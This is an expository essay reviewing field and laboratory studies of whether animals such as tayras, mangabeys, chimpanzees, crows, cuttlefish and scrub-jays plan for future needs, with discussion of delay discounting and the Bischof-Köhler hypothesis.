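Soley and Alvarado-Díaz also tested the hiding places. They put pieces of banana in the forest and in the plantation, and counted how many were left two days later. Animals had found fewer pieces in trees than on the ground, and fewer in the plantation than in the forest. So a tree in the plantation, like the one where Soley first saw a tayra collect its plantain, is a good place to hide fruit. But a tayra could come to prefer such places simply because its fruit was still there when it went back.

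The cognitive scientist Mathias Osvath, who believes that some apes plan, was not convinced that tayras do. He pointed out in *Do Tayras Plan for the Future?* that nobody knew whether the animals were hungry when they hid the fruit, so the study cannot count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. He thought the tayras might be imagining a future day when they would be hungry, which he would consider true planning, or might just have learned that fruit left for a few days becomes edible.

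Requiring an animal to picture a future meal seems too strict. If a tayra hides big green fruit because it has learned that such fruit turns sweet in a few days, premise 3 is true of it, whether or not it pictures eating the fruit. One way to test for this knowledge is to see whether an animal adjusts when fruit ripens faster than usual.

### Mangabeys and warm weather

Fruit ripens faster in warm weather. An animal that has only learned how many days to stay away should ignore the temperature, while one that knows this might come back sooner after a hot spell. Janmaat, Byrne and Zuberbühler looked for this effect in grey-cheeked mangabeys, a species of monkey, in Kibale National Park, Uganda (*Primates Take Weather into Account when Searching for Fruits*, 2006). In the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Fruits of Enlightenment* (2006), Janmaat thanks Alain Houle for mentioning that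 more monkeys seemed to visit the fig trees on sunny days.

Ripe figs of the main species in the study are hard for a monkey to find. The trees do not all fruit at the same time, so finding figs in one tree is little help in predicting whether the next has any. Ripe figs have no distinctive colour or size, and the monkeys test them one at a time by squeezing. Unripe figs are also a source of food because they often contain weevil larvae, which the mangabeys pull out and eat. Warmth also affects how fast insect larvae develop.

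Janmaat and two colleagues chose 80 fig trees in advance, each at least 200 metres from the next, and had observers follow a single group of 18 to 24 monkeys from dawn to dusk for 210 days. When the group came within 100 metres of one of the trees, one observer stayed with the monkeys and another ran to the tree to check its fruit. The next time the group came that close, typically about five days later, the observers recorded whether any monkey went on to the trunk (a revisit) or the group passed by (a bypass). The researchers compared the average daily maximum temperature since the last visit for revisits and bypasses.

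| Trees that the group approached again | Revisits | Bypasses | p value for warmer days before revisits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had fruit at the last visit | 143 | 91 | 0.041 |
| Had no fruit at the last visit | 49 | 92 | 0.526 |
| Had fruit at the last visit, no ripe fruit now | 90 | 71 | 0.017 |

The first p value means that if temperature made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred. Temperature had no detectable effect on how often the monkeys climbed trees that had been empty, as one would expect if they were keeping track of fruit. If warm weather just made them more willing to climb, they should have climbed the empty trees more as well.

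The last row of the table controls for sensory cues. A tree is more likely to have ripe figs after a warm week, and the monkeys might just see or smell them from a distance. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without any tree that had ripe fruit when the group came back. This left mostly unripe figs, which had no smell beyond 20 centimetres and showed no outward sign of how far the larvae inside had grown. The effect was still there. To rule out the sound of other animals feeding as a cue, the researchers also excluded every approach where another fruit-eating species had reached the tree first.

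Janmaat and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. The monkeys travelled further on hot days, but they had not travelled further on the days when they revisited a tree than on the days when they passed one by. Neither the temperature at the first visit nor the temperature on the hottest day since then made a detectable difference, but the average temperature over the intervening days did. The researchers infer that the monkeys somehow combined the weather of several days, though they acknowledge that how the monkeys registered such subtle differences in temperature "remains elusive".

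Even so, the evidence is rather weak. In the researchers' regression, each extra degree raised the odds of a revisit by about 13%. Starting from the overall rate of 61% for trees that had fruit, one more degree would raise the revisit rate to about 64%. The paper also contains more than forty p values, and the researchers did not use a stricter threshold to account for this, arguing that they were testing specific hypotheses. That is a fair defence of the main prediction, but the p value of 0.041 would fail even a correction for two tests. The lowest p value for temperature, 0.006, would pass a correction for eight tests but not for forty. It came from trees without ripe fruit, counting only the days strictly between the two approaches.

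Another limitation is that the 234 approaches to trees that had carried fruit came from one group of monkeys and at most 35 trees, so the same trees appear many times. A favourite tree that happened to have a large crop in a warm month would add many revisits after warm days even if the monkeys ignored the weather. The researchers found that revisits were spread randomly over the study rather than bunched together, which makes this less likely. But the study needs to be repeated with other groups before anyone relies much on its result.

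### Keeping track of the present

Janmaat and colleagues think the result fits a combination of an episodic-like memory of whether a particular tree had fruit and a general understanding that warmth and sun make fruit ripen. Even if the result is right, neither of these has to involve the future, and on one account of animal minds, they never do.

In *Thinking in and about time* (2018), the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack distinguish two systems for dealing with a changing world. Temporal updating keeps a picture of how things are now and revises it as things change. Temporal reasoning also represents other times, so the thinker can consider what happened on Monday or what will have happened by Friday. They argue that adult humans have both systems, that animals have only the first, and that children begin with only the first and gradually learn to reason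 about time.

An invented example shows what a mangabey could do by updating alone. Suppose figs ripen after receiving 60 units of warmth, and each day adds one unit for every degree its maximum temperature is above 15°C. The monkey finds unripe figs and stores a running total for that tree, starting at zero. Five days at 27°C add 12 units each and bring the total to 60, so the monkey goes to the tree when the group next comes near. Five days at 25°C bring the total only to 50, so the monkey passes by. This monkey would behave as Janmaat and colleagues describe while storing only one number for how ripe the figs are now, with no record of each past day's weather and no estimate for tomorrow.

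A monkey that could reason about time could do more with the same knowledge. If the total was 40 one evening, it could work out that two more days at 25°C would ripen the figs, and stay in that part of the forest. The mangabey study couldn't have detected this, because it recorded only what the monkeys did within 100 metres of a tree. At that distance, the monkey has to decide whether the tree is worth visiting now. The monkeys also gave up nothing and prepared nothing, so the first two premises of the argument from waiting don't apply to them. The study is more about what mangabeys remember, and perhaps what they understand about fruit, than about whether they look ahead.

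Updating can also explain some better-controlled results. In *Mandrills learn two-day time intervals in a naturalistic foraging situation*, researchers buried carrots and grapes for captive mandrills at six marked places and replaced the food every two days at three of them and every five days at the others. The mandrills learned the two-day interval. The researchers expected this ability to help wild mandrills plan their return to unripe fruit, but an animal can learn that food is back after two days by using something like a timer for each place, which only has to show whether the time is up.

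At least one experiment in *Time-mapping and future-oriented behavior in free-ranging wild fruit bats* (2024) has a similar limitation. The researchers kept Egyptian fruit bats in their colony for between one day and a week, so that the bats could not check on the trees. Harten, one of the researchers, explains in *Fruit bats can remember the past and plan for the future* that bats kept in for one day went back to the trees they had visited the night before. After a week, the older bats used their experience to avoid some of those trees. This is stronger evidence than the mangabey findings that an animal takes account of elapsed time, because the experimenters decided how long the bats stayed in. But a bat could avoid a tree after a week by judging that its fruit is already gone, without thinking about the future.

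Viera and Margolis object to the account in *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time*, arguing that animals can represent at least some relations in time between events they perceive. Their evidence comes from experiments on the order of events across different senses, such as whether a sound came before or after a flash. If they are right, the claim that animals represent nothing about time is too strong. But an animal could hear which of two sounds came first without being able to think about the future, and Viera and Margolis allow that animals may be incapable of mental time travel.

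Osvath and Can Kabadayi, who tested planning in ravens, doubt that there are two systems. In *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019), they argue that the two systems are too narrow to help explain how thinking about time evolved, and they complain that Hoerl and McCormack misdescribed the raven results. Their point about evolution is reasonable, because some species pass planning tests that others fail, and the account does not explain why if every non-human animal has only the same updating system.

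Hoerl and McCormack could answer that species with the same system may differ in how much they remember, how quickly they learn or how well they resist a reward in front of them. That is plausible, so the objection doesn't refute them. But then memory, learning and self-control explain why a raven succeeds where another bird fails, and the claim that both birds only update explains very little. In their 2019 reply to commentators, *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, Hoerl and McCormack discuss several kinds of animal behaviour that critics had cited against them and defend the view that animals cannot reason about time.

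The tayras' behavior is harder to explain by updating than the mangabeys'. When a tayra picks a green plantain, a tayra with an accurate picture of the present would represent the fruit as inedible. Keeping that picture up to date can explain why it returns to the bromeliad on the right day, but not why it picked and hid the plantain. The explanation could be a belief about the days ahead, but it could also be an inborn urge to hide fruit or a learned policy. Hoerl and McCormack can accept either of the last two without attributing thoughts about the future to tayras.

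### Chimpanzees and tomorrow's figs

After studying the mangabeys, Janmaat turned to chimpanzees in the Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire. Chimpanzees usually build a new nest in a tree each evening, so an observer can see where an animal chose to sleep and where it went for breakfast. Janmaat and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology followed five adult females for 275 full days during three periods when fruit was scarce.

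Some of the fruit that chimpanzees eat for breakfast, such as figs, does not last long, and an animal that arrives an hour late may find that others have eaten it. Figs are soft and unprotected, and more animal species eat them than eat the fruit of any other plant genus, according to *What animals do not do or fail to find*, a review of field methods that uses the Taï work as an example. When the researchers visited trees where the chimpanzees fed, they were more likely to find monkeys, hornbills and squirrels in fig trees than in other fruit trees. Janmaat had already argued in her thesis that competition for fruit, rather than the difficulty of mapping a forest, could have driven the evolution of primate intelligence.

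The female chimpanzees left their nests earlier when they were going to eat very short-lived fruit, especially when it was far away. On a fifth of these mornings, they set off before sunrise, according to the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig*. Leopards make the forest floor dangerous in the dark, and one of the chimpanzees had recently lost a son to a leopard. For other kinds of fruit, the females got up later if the tree was further away, according to Yong (2014) in *The Early Chimp Gets The Fig*.

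They also placed their nests more in the direction of the next day's breakfast when that breakfast was short-lived fruit. Yong writes that before a breakfast of figs, one could draw a fairly straight line from where a female had eaten the evening before, through her nest, to the fig tree. The nest was often off to one side when the next breakfast was something else.

Several simple explanations seem not to work. The females usually couldn't see the fig tree from the nest. If the smell of figs had woken them, they should have left earliest when the figs were closest, but they left earliest when the figs were farthest away. Janmaat never saw a female use the same pair of sleeping and breakfast trees twice, so the females were not repeating a fixed route. Temperature, rainfall and the presence of males didn't explain the pattern either.

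In a companion paper, *Taï chimpanzees anticipate revisiting high-valued fruit trees from further distances*, Ban, Boesch and Janmaat (2014) used the same five females and the same 275 days to study what the chimpanzees remembered about a tree. On each female's route to a tree where she had fed before, they found the last point at which she had clearly changed direction. They then measured how far she travelled from that point before she could have seen or smelled the tree. To estimate this range, assistants walked away from each tree until they could no longer see it or smell its fruit.

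The chimpanzees headed for a tree from further away if, on the last visit, they had rejected fewer of its fruits or had made food grunts, the calls they give over food they like. Ban and colleagues also found signs that the females anticipated how much fruit they would find. The analysis accounted for how hungry a female was and whether other animals were already in the tree. The evidence for differences between individuals was weaker, because only two of the five females had enough observations for the more cautious statistical model. A second model included all five, but such models produce more false positives.

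This makes it very likely that a female walking towards a distant tree is heading for that tree, and is acting on her memory of it long before she can perceive it. But she may be acting only on a present desire, wanting the figs now and knowing where they are.

The same could be true of the nests. Suppose a female finishes her evening meal and sets off towards a tree she knows has ripe figs. Darkness falls before she arrives, so she builds a nest where she is and carries on in the morning. Her last meal, her nest and her breakfast would lie on a line, even though she had never thought about the morning. She might not set off the evening before for other fruit, so her nest could then be anywhere. An interrupted journey explains the straight lines about as well as a plan for breakfast, unless the researchers can show that females stopped while they still had time to reach the figs, or went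 out of their way to sleep on the right side of them.

The departure times are harder to explain in this way. An animal that simply wants figs more than other fruit might leave earlier for figs, but it would have no reason to leave even earlier when the figs are far away, and a long walk through the dark ought to put it off. The pattern makes sense if the chimpanzee's arrival time matters. The Max Planck Society quotes Janmaat as saying that the females were likely making up for travel time to get there before their competitors. To reason like that, a chimpanzee would have to represent a later time when monkeys will be in the tree.

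She could also have learned to behave like that without reasoning about it. An adult female has walked to many fig trees. If she found little fruit when she left late for distant trees and ate well when she left early, the learning model predicts that she would come to leave early for them. She could link the action to the reward much more easily than a tayra could, because she reaches the figs in one continuous walk from the nest rather than days later. Her rule would be something like "if the figs are far, go while it is dark". This is more sophisticated than responding to a sight or smell, since she has to remember which tree she is going to and how far it is, but she would not need to think about what the monkeys will do later.

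The primatologist Carel van Schaik, who was not involved in the study, told Yong that the chimpanzees were "not simply prisoners of the present". That may well be true, and the early departures are the best evidence for it in any of these field studies. He also thought that the evidence was moving towards the conclusion that great apes engage in mental time travel in their everyday lives. This goes too far, because a chimpanzee could get up early because it knew that distant figs run out quickly, without imagining a particular future meal.

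Better evidence could come from trees whose fruit is not ripe when a chimpanzee goes to bed. If a female regularly nested beside figs that were hard in the evening but would be soft by morning, and ignored figs that needed another week, she could not be finishing a journey to food she already wanted. Her picture of the tree that evening would not explain her choice either. A learned rule still might, if she had often slept beside nearly ripe figs before. The strongest evidence would therefore be a female making the same choice with a kind of fruit she had seen ripen only once.

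## Waiting for a larger or better reward

When a chimpanzee sets off for a fig tree before dawn, observers can't tell exactly what she gave up by leaving early or how good she expected the figs to be. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls what the animal can have now, what it can have later and how long it must wait. In psychology, delay of gratification means giving up a reward available now for a larger or better one later. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument from waiting are true of any animal that does this, so only premise 3 remains to be established.

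### Choosing, accumulating and exchanging

The simplest procedure is the intertemporal choice task, in which the subject picks either a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later. A pigeon might peck one key for two grains immediately or another for six grains after 20 seconds, and it cannot switch after pecking.

In an accumulation task, the experimenter adds food to a pile within the subject's reach, one piece at a time, and stops as soon as the subject starts to eat. In an exchange task, the subject receives a small or unexciting piece of food, has to keep it for a while, and can then hand it back for something better. Eating it ends the trial. In *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) class both as delay maintenance tasks, because the subject must resist the food throughout the delay.

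How long a species waits depends a lot on the procedure. Among non-human primates, only great apes have accepted delays of more than a minute in choice tasks, according to *Carrion crows cannot overcome impulsive choice in a quantitative exchange task* (2012). But in *Accepting loss*, Ramseyer, Pelé and colleagues (2005) found that six brown capuchin monkeys could wait several minutes in an exchange task if they had to give back only part of the food. Ranking species by their longest waits would be a mistake unless they all did the same task.

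### Children, chimpanzees, crows and cuttlefish

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Stanford marshmallow test of 1972, in which the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues offered young children one marshmallow immediately, or two if they waited. About half of children aged three to five wait for both, according to an article in The Conversation. The test became famous because children who waited longer seemed to do better later in life, socially and at school. Miller and colleagues note that Watts, Duncan and Quan, who used a more representative American sample, found no such link with teenage behaviour once they had accounted for family background and parental education. With or without that link, hardly anyone doubts that a child who waits is expecting the second marshmallow, because an adult has told the child about it, whereas an animal has to learn from experience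 what waiting brings.

Dufour, Pelé and colleagues (2007), in *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) anticipation of food return*, gave five chimpanzees a small piece of cookie that they could later return for a larger piece. When the larger piece was two, four or eight times the size, three of the five waited for up to four minutes. When it was 40 times the size, four of the five waited for up to eight minutes. On long delays, the chimpanzees gave up earlier than their general ability to wait would predict. A chimpanzee that held on for as long as it could should have lasted about as long whatever the delay. Dufour and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees were weighing the size of the reward against how long they expected to wait.

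Crows and ravens will also wait, but mostly for better food rather than more of it. In Dufour, Wascher and colleagues' *Corvids can decide if a future exchange is worth waiting for* (2011), birds could wait to swap bread, which they didn't much like, for grape, cheese or sausage. They often held on to the bread for more than a few seconds, and two sometimes waited a couple of minutes.

Claudia Wascher then offered six of the crows more of the same food. She gave each bird a piece of cheese, showed it two, four or eight pieces in her other hand, and after about two seconds held out her palm to take back the first piece. Each bird had 108 trials. Three never made the exchange, and the others made it once, five times and 13 times, a total of 19 exchanges in 648 trials. In a separate test, the crows reliably picked four or eight pieces over one when their beaks were empty, so they could tell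 which pile was bigger and wanted it. Gizmodo reported a later experiment on seven crows and five ravens, with delays from a few seconds to ten minutes. According to Scientific American's *Self-Controlled Crows Ace the Marshmallow Test*, the birds would hold a piece of bread to get sausage but not to get a second piece of bread.

Cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, last shared an ancestor with any of these animals more than half a billion years ago. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) put a piece of king prawn in one transparent chamber and a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer, in another. The animal could eat the prawn immediately or wait for the shrimp's chamber to open. The researchers raised the delay step by step from ten seconds, and the longest that each cuttlefish managed to wait was between 50 and 130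 seconds. Those that waited longer were also better at a learning task in which the rewarded stimulus switched halfway through. Two other cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge.

According to the University of Texas Marine Science Institute's *The Self Control of Cuttlefish*, the cuttlefish knew from training that the chambers could open late and that approaching one prey made the other inaccessible. So they might have learned just to hold still whenever they saw two chambers. To check, the researchers included trials in which the cuttlefish could see the shrimp but never get it. Schnell told Hakai Magazine that an animal with flexible self-control should take the prawn in that case, and the cuttlefish did.

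Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, ran a similar test on ten Eurasian jays. One drawer held a mealworm and another held bread or cheese. The shape of a black symbol on each drawer showed whether the food would be available now, later or never. When the alternative to the mealworm was their second-favourite food, the jays' longest waits ranged from 20 to 320 seconds. They started eating the alternative much sooner when they could not get the mealworm.

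### How delay lowers the value of a reward

Animals generally treat a reward as worth less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call discounting. A simple formula fits many of their choices:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the equation V = A/(1 + kD), A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, V is the amount the animal would accept immediately instead, and k measures how steeply the value falls with delay. If k is 0.1 per second, six pieces of food after 20 seconds are worth 6/(1 + 0.1 × 20) = 2, so the animal should be indifferent between waiting for them and having two pieces now. If the delay were 10 seconds, the six pieces would be worth three and the animal should wait. If it were 40 seconds, they would be worth 1.2 and the animal should take the two pieces.

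The curve is a hyperbola, steep at first and then flatter, so a preference can reverse when both delays grow by the same amount. With the same k, an animal prefers two pieces now to five pieces after 20 seconds, because the five are worth only 1.67. If the experimenter adds 30 seconds to both delays, the two pieces are worth 0.5 and the five are worth 0.83, so the animal should now choose the five. Many people show a similar reversal with money, preferring $50 now to $100 in six months but $100 in a year to $50 in six months, according to *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*. If value fell by a constant percentage each second, adding the same delay to both options would never change which one was better.

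An animal's choices can fit this formula even if the animal never calculates it. Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2013), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, suggest that animals store the size and delay of the reward that followed each cue, along with how much they have earned over a recent stretch of time. They then choose the option with the highest rate of reward over that stretch and the coming delay combined. If the stretch is ten seconds long and the animal earned nothing in it, taking two pieces now gives two pieces in ten seconds, and waiting 20 seconds for six pieces gives six in 30 seconds, which is the same rate. The theory therefore gives the same answer as the formula when k equals one divided by the length of the stretch.

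If the animal had recently been getting a piece every ten seconds, it would miss two pieces during a 20-second wait. The six pieces would then be worth (6 − 2)/3, or about 1.3, so it should take the two instead. Two animals could therefore differ in patience simply because one had recently been getting more food.

The theory also predicts that animals will ignore delays after a reward, even when this gets them less food. Suppose an animal can either take two pieces now and wait 30 seconds for the next choice, or wait 20 seconds for six pieces and then another ten seconds for the next choice. Either way, a round lasts 30 seconds, so an animal that always waits for the six gets 12 pieces a minute and one that never does gets four. An animal with a k of 0.1 should still be indifferent, and one with a higher k should always take the two. Namboodiri and colleagues cite several experiments in which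 animals' choices were insensitive to delays after the reward. They attribute this to the limits of associative learning, which links a cue with the reward that follows it but does not link the choice with the pause after the meal.

This is fairly good evidence that the animals weren't thinking about the next few minutes as a whole. They may still have expected something, since an animal that looked ahead only to its next mouthful would make the same mistake.

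### How long it pays to wait

Taking the smaller reward is sometimes the sensible choice. Miller and colleagues list several costs of waiting: the animal could be doing something else, the food could disappear, a competitor could get there first, or a predator could put an end to the whole business. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a general rule, which is to wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate and collect it when the two are equal. If the only reason for discounting is the risk of losing the reward, its expected value at time t is

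V(t) = R(t) × G(t)

where R is the size of the reward and G is the chance that it is still there. V rises for as long as R grows by a larger percentage each second than G shrinks.

Suppose that in an accumulation task the pile grows by one piece a second, and a rival may steal all of it at any moment, at a rate of 5% per second. After ten seconds, the pile has ten pieces and is growing by 10% a second, so the animal should keep waiting. After 20 seconds, it is growing by only 5% a second, so the animal should eat. Allowing for theft, a plan to eat after ten seconds yields about 6.1 pieces on average, compared with 7.4 for 20 seconds and 6.7 for 30. If the risk of theft doubled to 10% per second, the animal should eat after ten seconds.

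To follow this rule, an animal only has to respond to the pile in front of it. If the risk had been about the same for many generations, natural selection could have produced animals that start eating when a pile reaches about 20 pieces. The simple learner described earlier could also learn the rule from experience, by coming to store a higher value for waiting than for eating when the pile is small, and a lower one when it is large. Those values would not represent the future pile or the thief.

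Seed, Clayton and colleagues, in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, give the example of a green apple, which an animal should leave to ripen but eat before it goes mouldy. The best time to eat it depends on the temperature, the humidity and the competition. But an animal that eats apples when they smell right would usually eat them close to the best time.

Seed and colleagues also describe evidence that patience evolved to suit each species' way of life. In a choice task, chimpanzees waited longer than bonobos. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys, which takes time and often fails, while bonobos eat a lot of ground vegetation that is nearly always available. In a statement from the Marine Biological Laboratory, the cuttlefish researchers suggest that cuttlefish may have become good at waiting as a by-product of how they camouflage themselves and hunt. Both ideas are plausible, but comparing two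 species can't establish much, because chimpanzees and bonobos differ in many other ways.

The rule does not explain all the impatience that experimenters see. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those measured in people and animals. But uncertainty about the risk may explain the shape of the curve. Food that has lasted a minute is probably in a safe place, so an animal that doesn't know the risk should worry less about each further second. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the average chance that the food is still there after D seconds is exactly 1/(1 + kD), which is the psychologists' formula. The preference reversals that look irrational in people could then be a reasonable response to not knowing the risk.

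### What a long wait measures

An animal may fail to wait because it cannot stop itself from eating. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) describes a study of 567 animals from 36 species that included a task with no delay, in which the animal had to reach around to the open side of a transparent cylinder to get food. Many reached straight for the food and hit the wall. An animal could make that mistake even if it understood the future well. The crows with cheese in their beaks may have had the same trouble, since they preferred more cheese when they didn't have to give any up. In the experiment with bread, the crows and ravens that lasted longest had put the food down or hidden it while they waited, which probably made it easier to resist.

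Inhibition also complicates the evidence from children. *Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children* notes that children get better at waiting between the ages of three and five. They get better at spoon tests at roughly the same ages. It is hard to tell from age alone whether an older child thinks more about the second marshmallow or is just better at resisting the first.

Waiting also depends on trust. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin tested whether children wait less for an unreliable adult, and Miller and colleagues report that they do. A child who has just seen the adult break a promise has a good reason to eat the marshmallow right away, and may be thinking about the future more carefully than a child who waits. Animals also have to judge how reliable the situation is. *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays* reports that the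 jays stopped choosing the delayed reward when another bird was present, whereas the crows kept choosing it. The jays may have been worried about theft, in which case the same bird could look patient or impatient depending on whether another bird is there.

Learned value is the hardest of these influences to separate from foresight. Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings to peck a blue key when hungry and a red key when partly full. Blue brought food after 15 seconds and red after 10. When the birds could later choose between the keys, they preferred blue, even though the timing of their pecks showed that they knew how long each key took. Seed and colleagues explain that the blue key had gained a higher value because the food had mattered more when the birds were hungry. So the starlings chose by how good each option had been in the past, rather than by how soon it would bring food.

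Someone who thinks these animals look ahead could reply that their waiting is too well adjusted to be a mere habit. The chimpanzees waited longer for a piece 40 times the size, and the crows held on to bread to get sausage but not to get more bread. The jays and cuttlefish stopped waiting when they could not get the better food. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes corvids as weighing the value of a reward against the time it takes, at least when the reward is better rather than bigger. An animal needs at least some expectation of the outcome to adjust its waiting to the quality of the reward and the length of the delay.

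I think this is right, but the expectation could be very thin.

The jays had learned beforehand what each symbol meant, so each symbol could have a stored value, high if it had led to mealworms and low if it had led to nothing. The jays could also see the mealworm behind a transparent panel the whole time, and Wascher's crows could see the extra cheese, so the birds may simply have wanted the food they saw. Schnell and colleagues had expected the jays to wait longer when the alternative was their third-favourite food rather than their second, but found no significant difference. With only ten birds, they could easily have missed a difference, though the reply relies on this sort of adjustment. The results also don't show whether a jay would stop waiting at once if it had lost its appetite for mealworms somewhere else, as the outcome devaluation test requires.

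The chimpanzees' habit of giving up early on long delays is more impressive, because they can't see a delay. They must have learned something about how long the wait would be. Holding on to the cookie may have lost value for them because, on earlier long trials, they had eaten it before the time was up and earned nothing. Or they may have expected a big piece of cookie in several minutes and decided that it wasn't worth the wait. In that case they had a belief about a later time, and premise 3 would be true of them. Dufour and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, but they also suggest that several minutes may be about as far ahead as chimpanzees can anticipate. Five chimpanzees are too few to settle either point, and a limit found in a task where the animal has to sit holding a cookie may not apply to other tasks.

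Even on the generous reading, the chimpanzee wants the cookie at both the start and the end of the trial. The same is true of the jay and its mealworm, and of the cuttlefish and its shrimp, so none of these experiments counts against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

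## Jays that store food for the next morning

Evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis has to show an animal preparing for a need it does not have yet. Birds that store food are good candidates, because they often hide it when they have plenty and eat it when they have little. The best-known test is an experiment on western scrub-jays (also called California scrub-jays) that Raby, Clayton and two colleagues published in 2007.

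### Two rooms, one without breakfast

The researchers housed each jay in a suite with two side rooms. On six consecutive mornings, they shut it in one of these rooms for two hours. One room always had breakfast in it and the other never did. The jay could then eat freely for the rest of the day. Milius reports in *Bird Plans* that the researchers ground up the food so that the jays couldn't hide any of it during this phase. According to the university's announcement, *New research shakes belief that forethought is unique to humans* (2007), on the sixth evening the researchers gave the jay whole pine nuts without warning and let it into both rooms.

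The eight jays hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room where they had gone hungry in the morning and 5.4 in the other, or about three quarters of the food in the first room, according to the review *Time in mind*. The p value was 0.02, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in fifty experiments. With so few birds, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 19 items for the difference.

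A jay that expected to wake up in the room without breakfast would have a good reason to store food there. It could not have learned to do so during the experiment, because no jay had hidden food in either room before, so none had found its own food there in the morning. The simple learner described earlier would have had no reward to learn from. Zentall's 2025 review, *Episodic Memory in Animals*, instead says that the jays stored food every night before the researchers moved them to one of the rooms, which would have given them several chances to learn. But *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) states that the jays could store food only once. Clayton, who helped run the original experiment, is a coauthor of that paper.

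Alternatively, the jays may have come to associate one of the rooms with hunger. If being in that room made them hungrier, they would probably have stored more there, because storing rises and falls with appetite. Clayton and colleagues describe how feeding jays a powdered food made them eat less of it afterwards and store less food, especially of that kind.

Raby and colleagues' second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Both rooms had breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other always had dog kibble. When the jays could store both foods one evening, they put more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. They had not gone hungry in either room, and a bird that was hungrier in one room should have stored more of both foods there. A narrower association could still explain the result. A jay that had repeatedly filled up on peanuts in one room might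 have come to want peanuts less there.

The experiments impressed people who had doubted earlier claims. Suddendorf told Milius that this was the first test of animal planning "to make a strong case", although he and Clayton agreed that it did not show that jays imagine the future as people do. Sara Shettleworth, who later defended "killjoy" explanations of clever behaviour, told Milius that the results "unambiguously" met the criteria for planning.

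### A habit of spreading food around

Shettleworth has also suggested a simpler explanation, which Amodio and colleagues call the Compensatory Caching Hypothesis. A jay may tend to store each kind of food in places where it has not found that food before. This would spread its supplies more evenly, so a thief who raided one place would not get everything of one kind. Amodio and colleagues cite some support from wild American crows, which carried walnuts up to two kilometres away and were never seen burying them close to the trees they came from.

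A jay with this habit would behave as the scrub-jays did in both experiments, putting nuts in the room where it had found no food and kibble in the room where it had found only peanuts. It would have to remember what it had found in each room, but it would not have to think about the next morning.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which a bird with this habit and a bird that looked ahead should store food in different places. They gave Eurasian jays 15 minutes each morning in one of three rooms. The rooms came round every three days, while food was there only every other day. For a jay that started with food, the nine mornings went like this:

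| Days | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Food | None | Food |
| 4–6 | None | Food | None |
| 7–9 | Food | None | Food |
| 10–12, if the pattern continued | None | Food | None |

About three hours after the ninth visit, the jay could store food in all three rooms. If it wanted to even out its supplies, it should have put most of the food in room B, where it had found food only once. If it was preparing for the next morning, it should have chosen room A. If it was preparing for the next three mornings, it should have used rooms A and C.

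The six jays did neither and spread their food fairly evenly. When the researchers compared several statistical models of the birds' choices, an even spread had a probability of 0.72, the compensating habit 0.16 and planning 0.002. An earlier version of the experiment, which compared two kinds of nut rather than food with no food, also supported neither explanation. The best model in that version, with a probability of 0.997, was that each bird had its own taste in nuts and ignored the rooms. However, one of the six jays in that version stored nothing, and another stored a single item.

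These results are weak evidence against planning. To prepare for day 10, a jay had to keep track of two overlapping cycles after only three short visits to each room. In Raby and colleagues' experiments, a given room always offered the same thing, and each visit lasted two hours. Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that with one test per bird, they could have missed all but a very large effect. For the same reason, they could have missed the compensating habit, which would explain the scrub-jays' behaviour but did not show up when they tested for it directly.

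Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, stayed closer to the original procedure but used another species. They report that the Canada jays tended to store food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays had done. This counts against the idea that all food-storing members of the crow family plan for breakfast, and also against the idea that they all even out their supplies.

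The two results may differ because the species tend to store food in different places. If Canada jays tend to hide food near where they find it, scrub-jays may tend to hide it somewhere else, and this habit may look like foresight only because it happens to suit the test. Alternatively, scrub-jays might be able to plan in a way that Canada jays can't, or the original result might be partly due to chance.

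Repeating the breakfast experiment with scrub-jays would help to decide between these possibilities. Amodio and colleagues called for a repeat in 2021, but nobody seems to have published one since. In their 2025 review of the evidence, Veit and colleagues, including Clayton, relied on the original experiment and noted that it had not replicated in Canada jays.

### Wanting one food now and another later

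The scrub-jays may have been acting on an appetite they already had, even if they were preparing for breakfast. *Time in mind* describes them as sated when they stored the nuts, but a bird that has eaten enough powdered food may still want a whole pine nut. If the jays were even slightly hungry that evening, a defender of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis can say that this hunger drove them to store the nuts, and that they merely remembered where food had been scarce. *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* reports that ensuring the animal does not already want the reward has been called the greatest challenge in testing whether animals think about the future.

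Experimenters can avoid this problem by using specific satiety, in which an animal that has eaten a lot of one food wants less of it for a while but still wants others. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used this effect in 2007 to make scrub-jays want one food when they were storing and a different one when they retrieved their stores.

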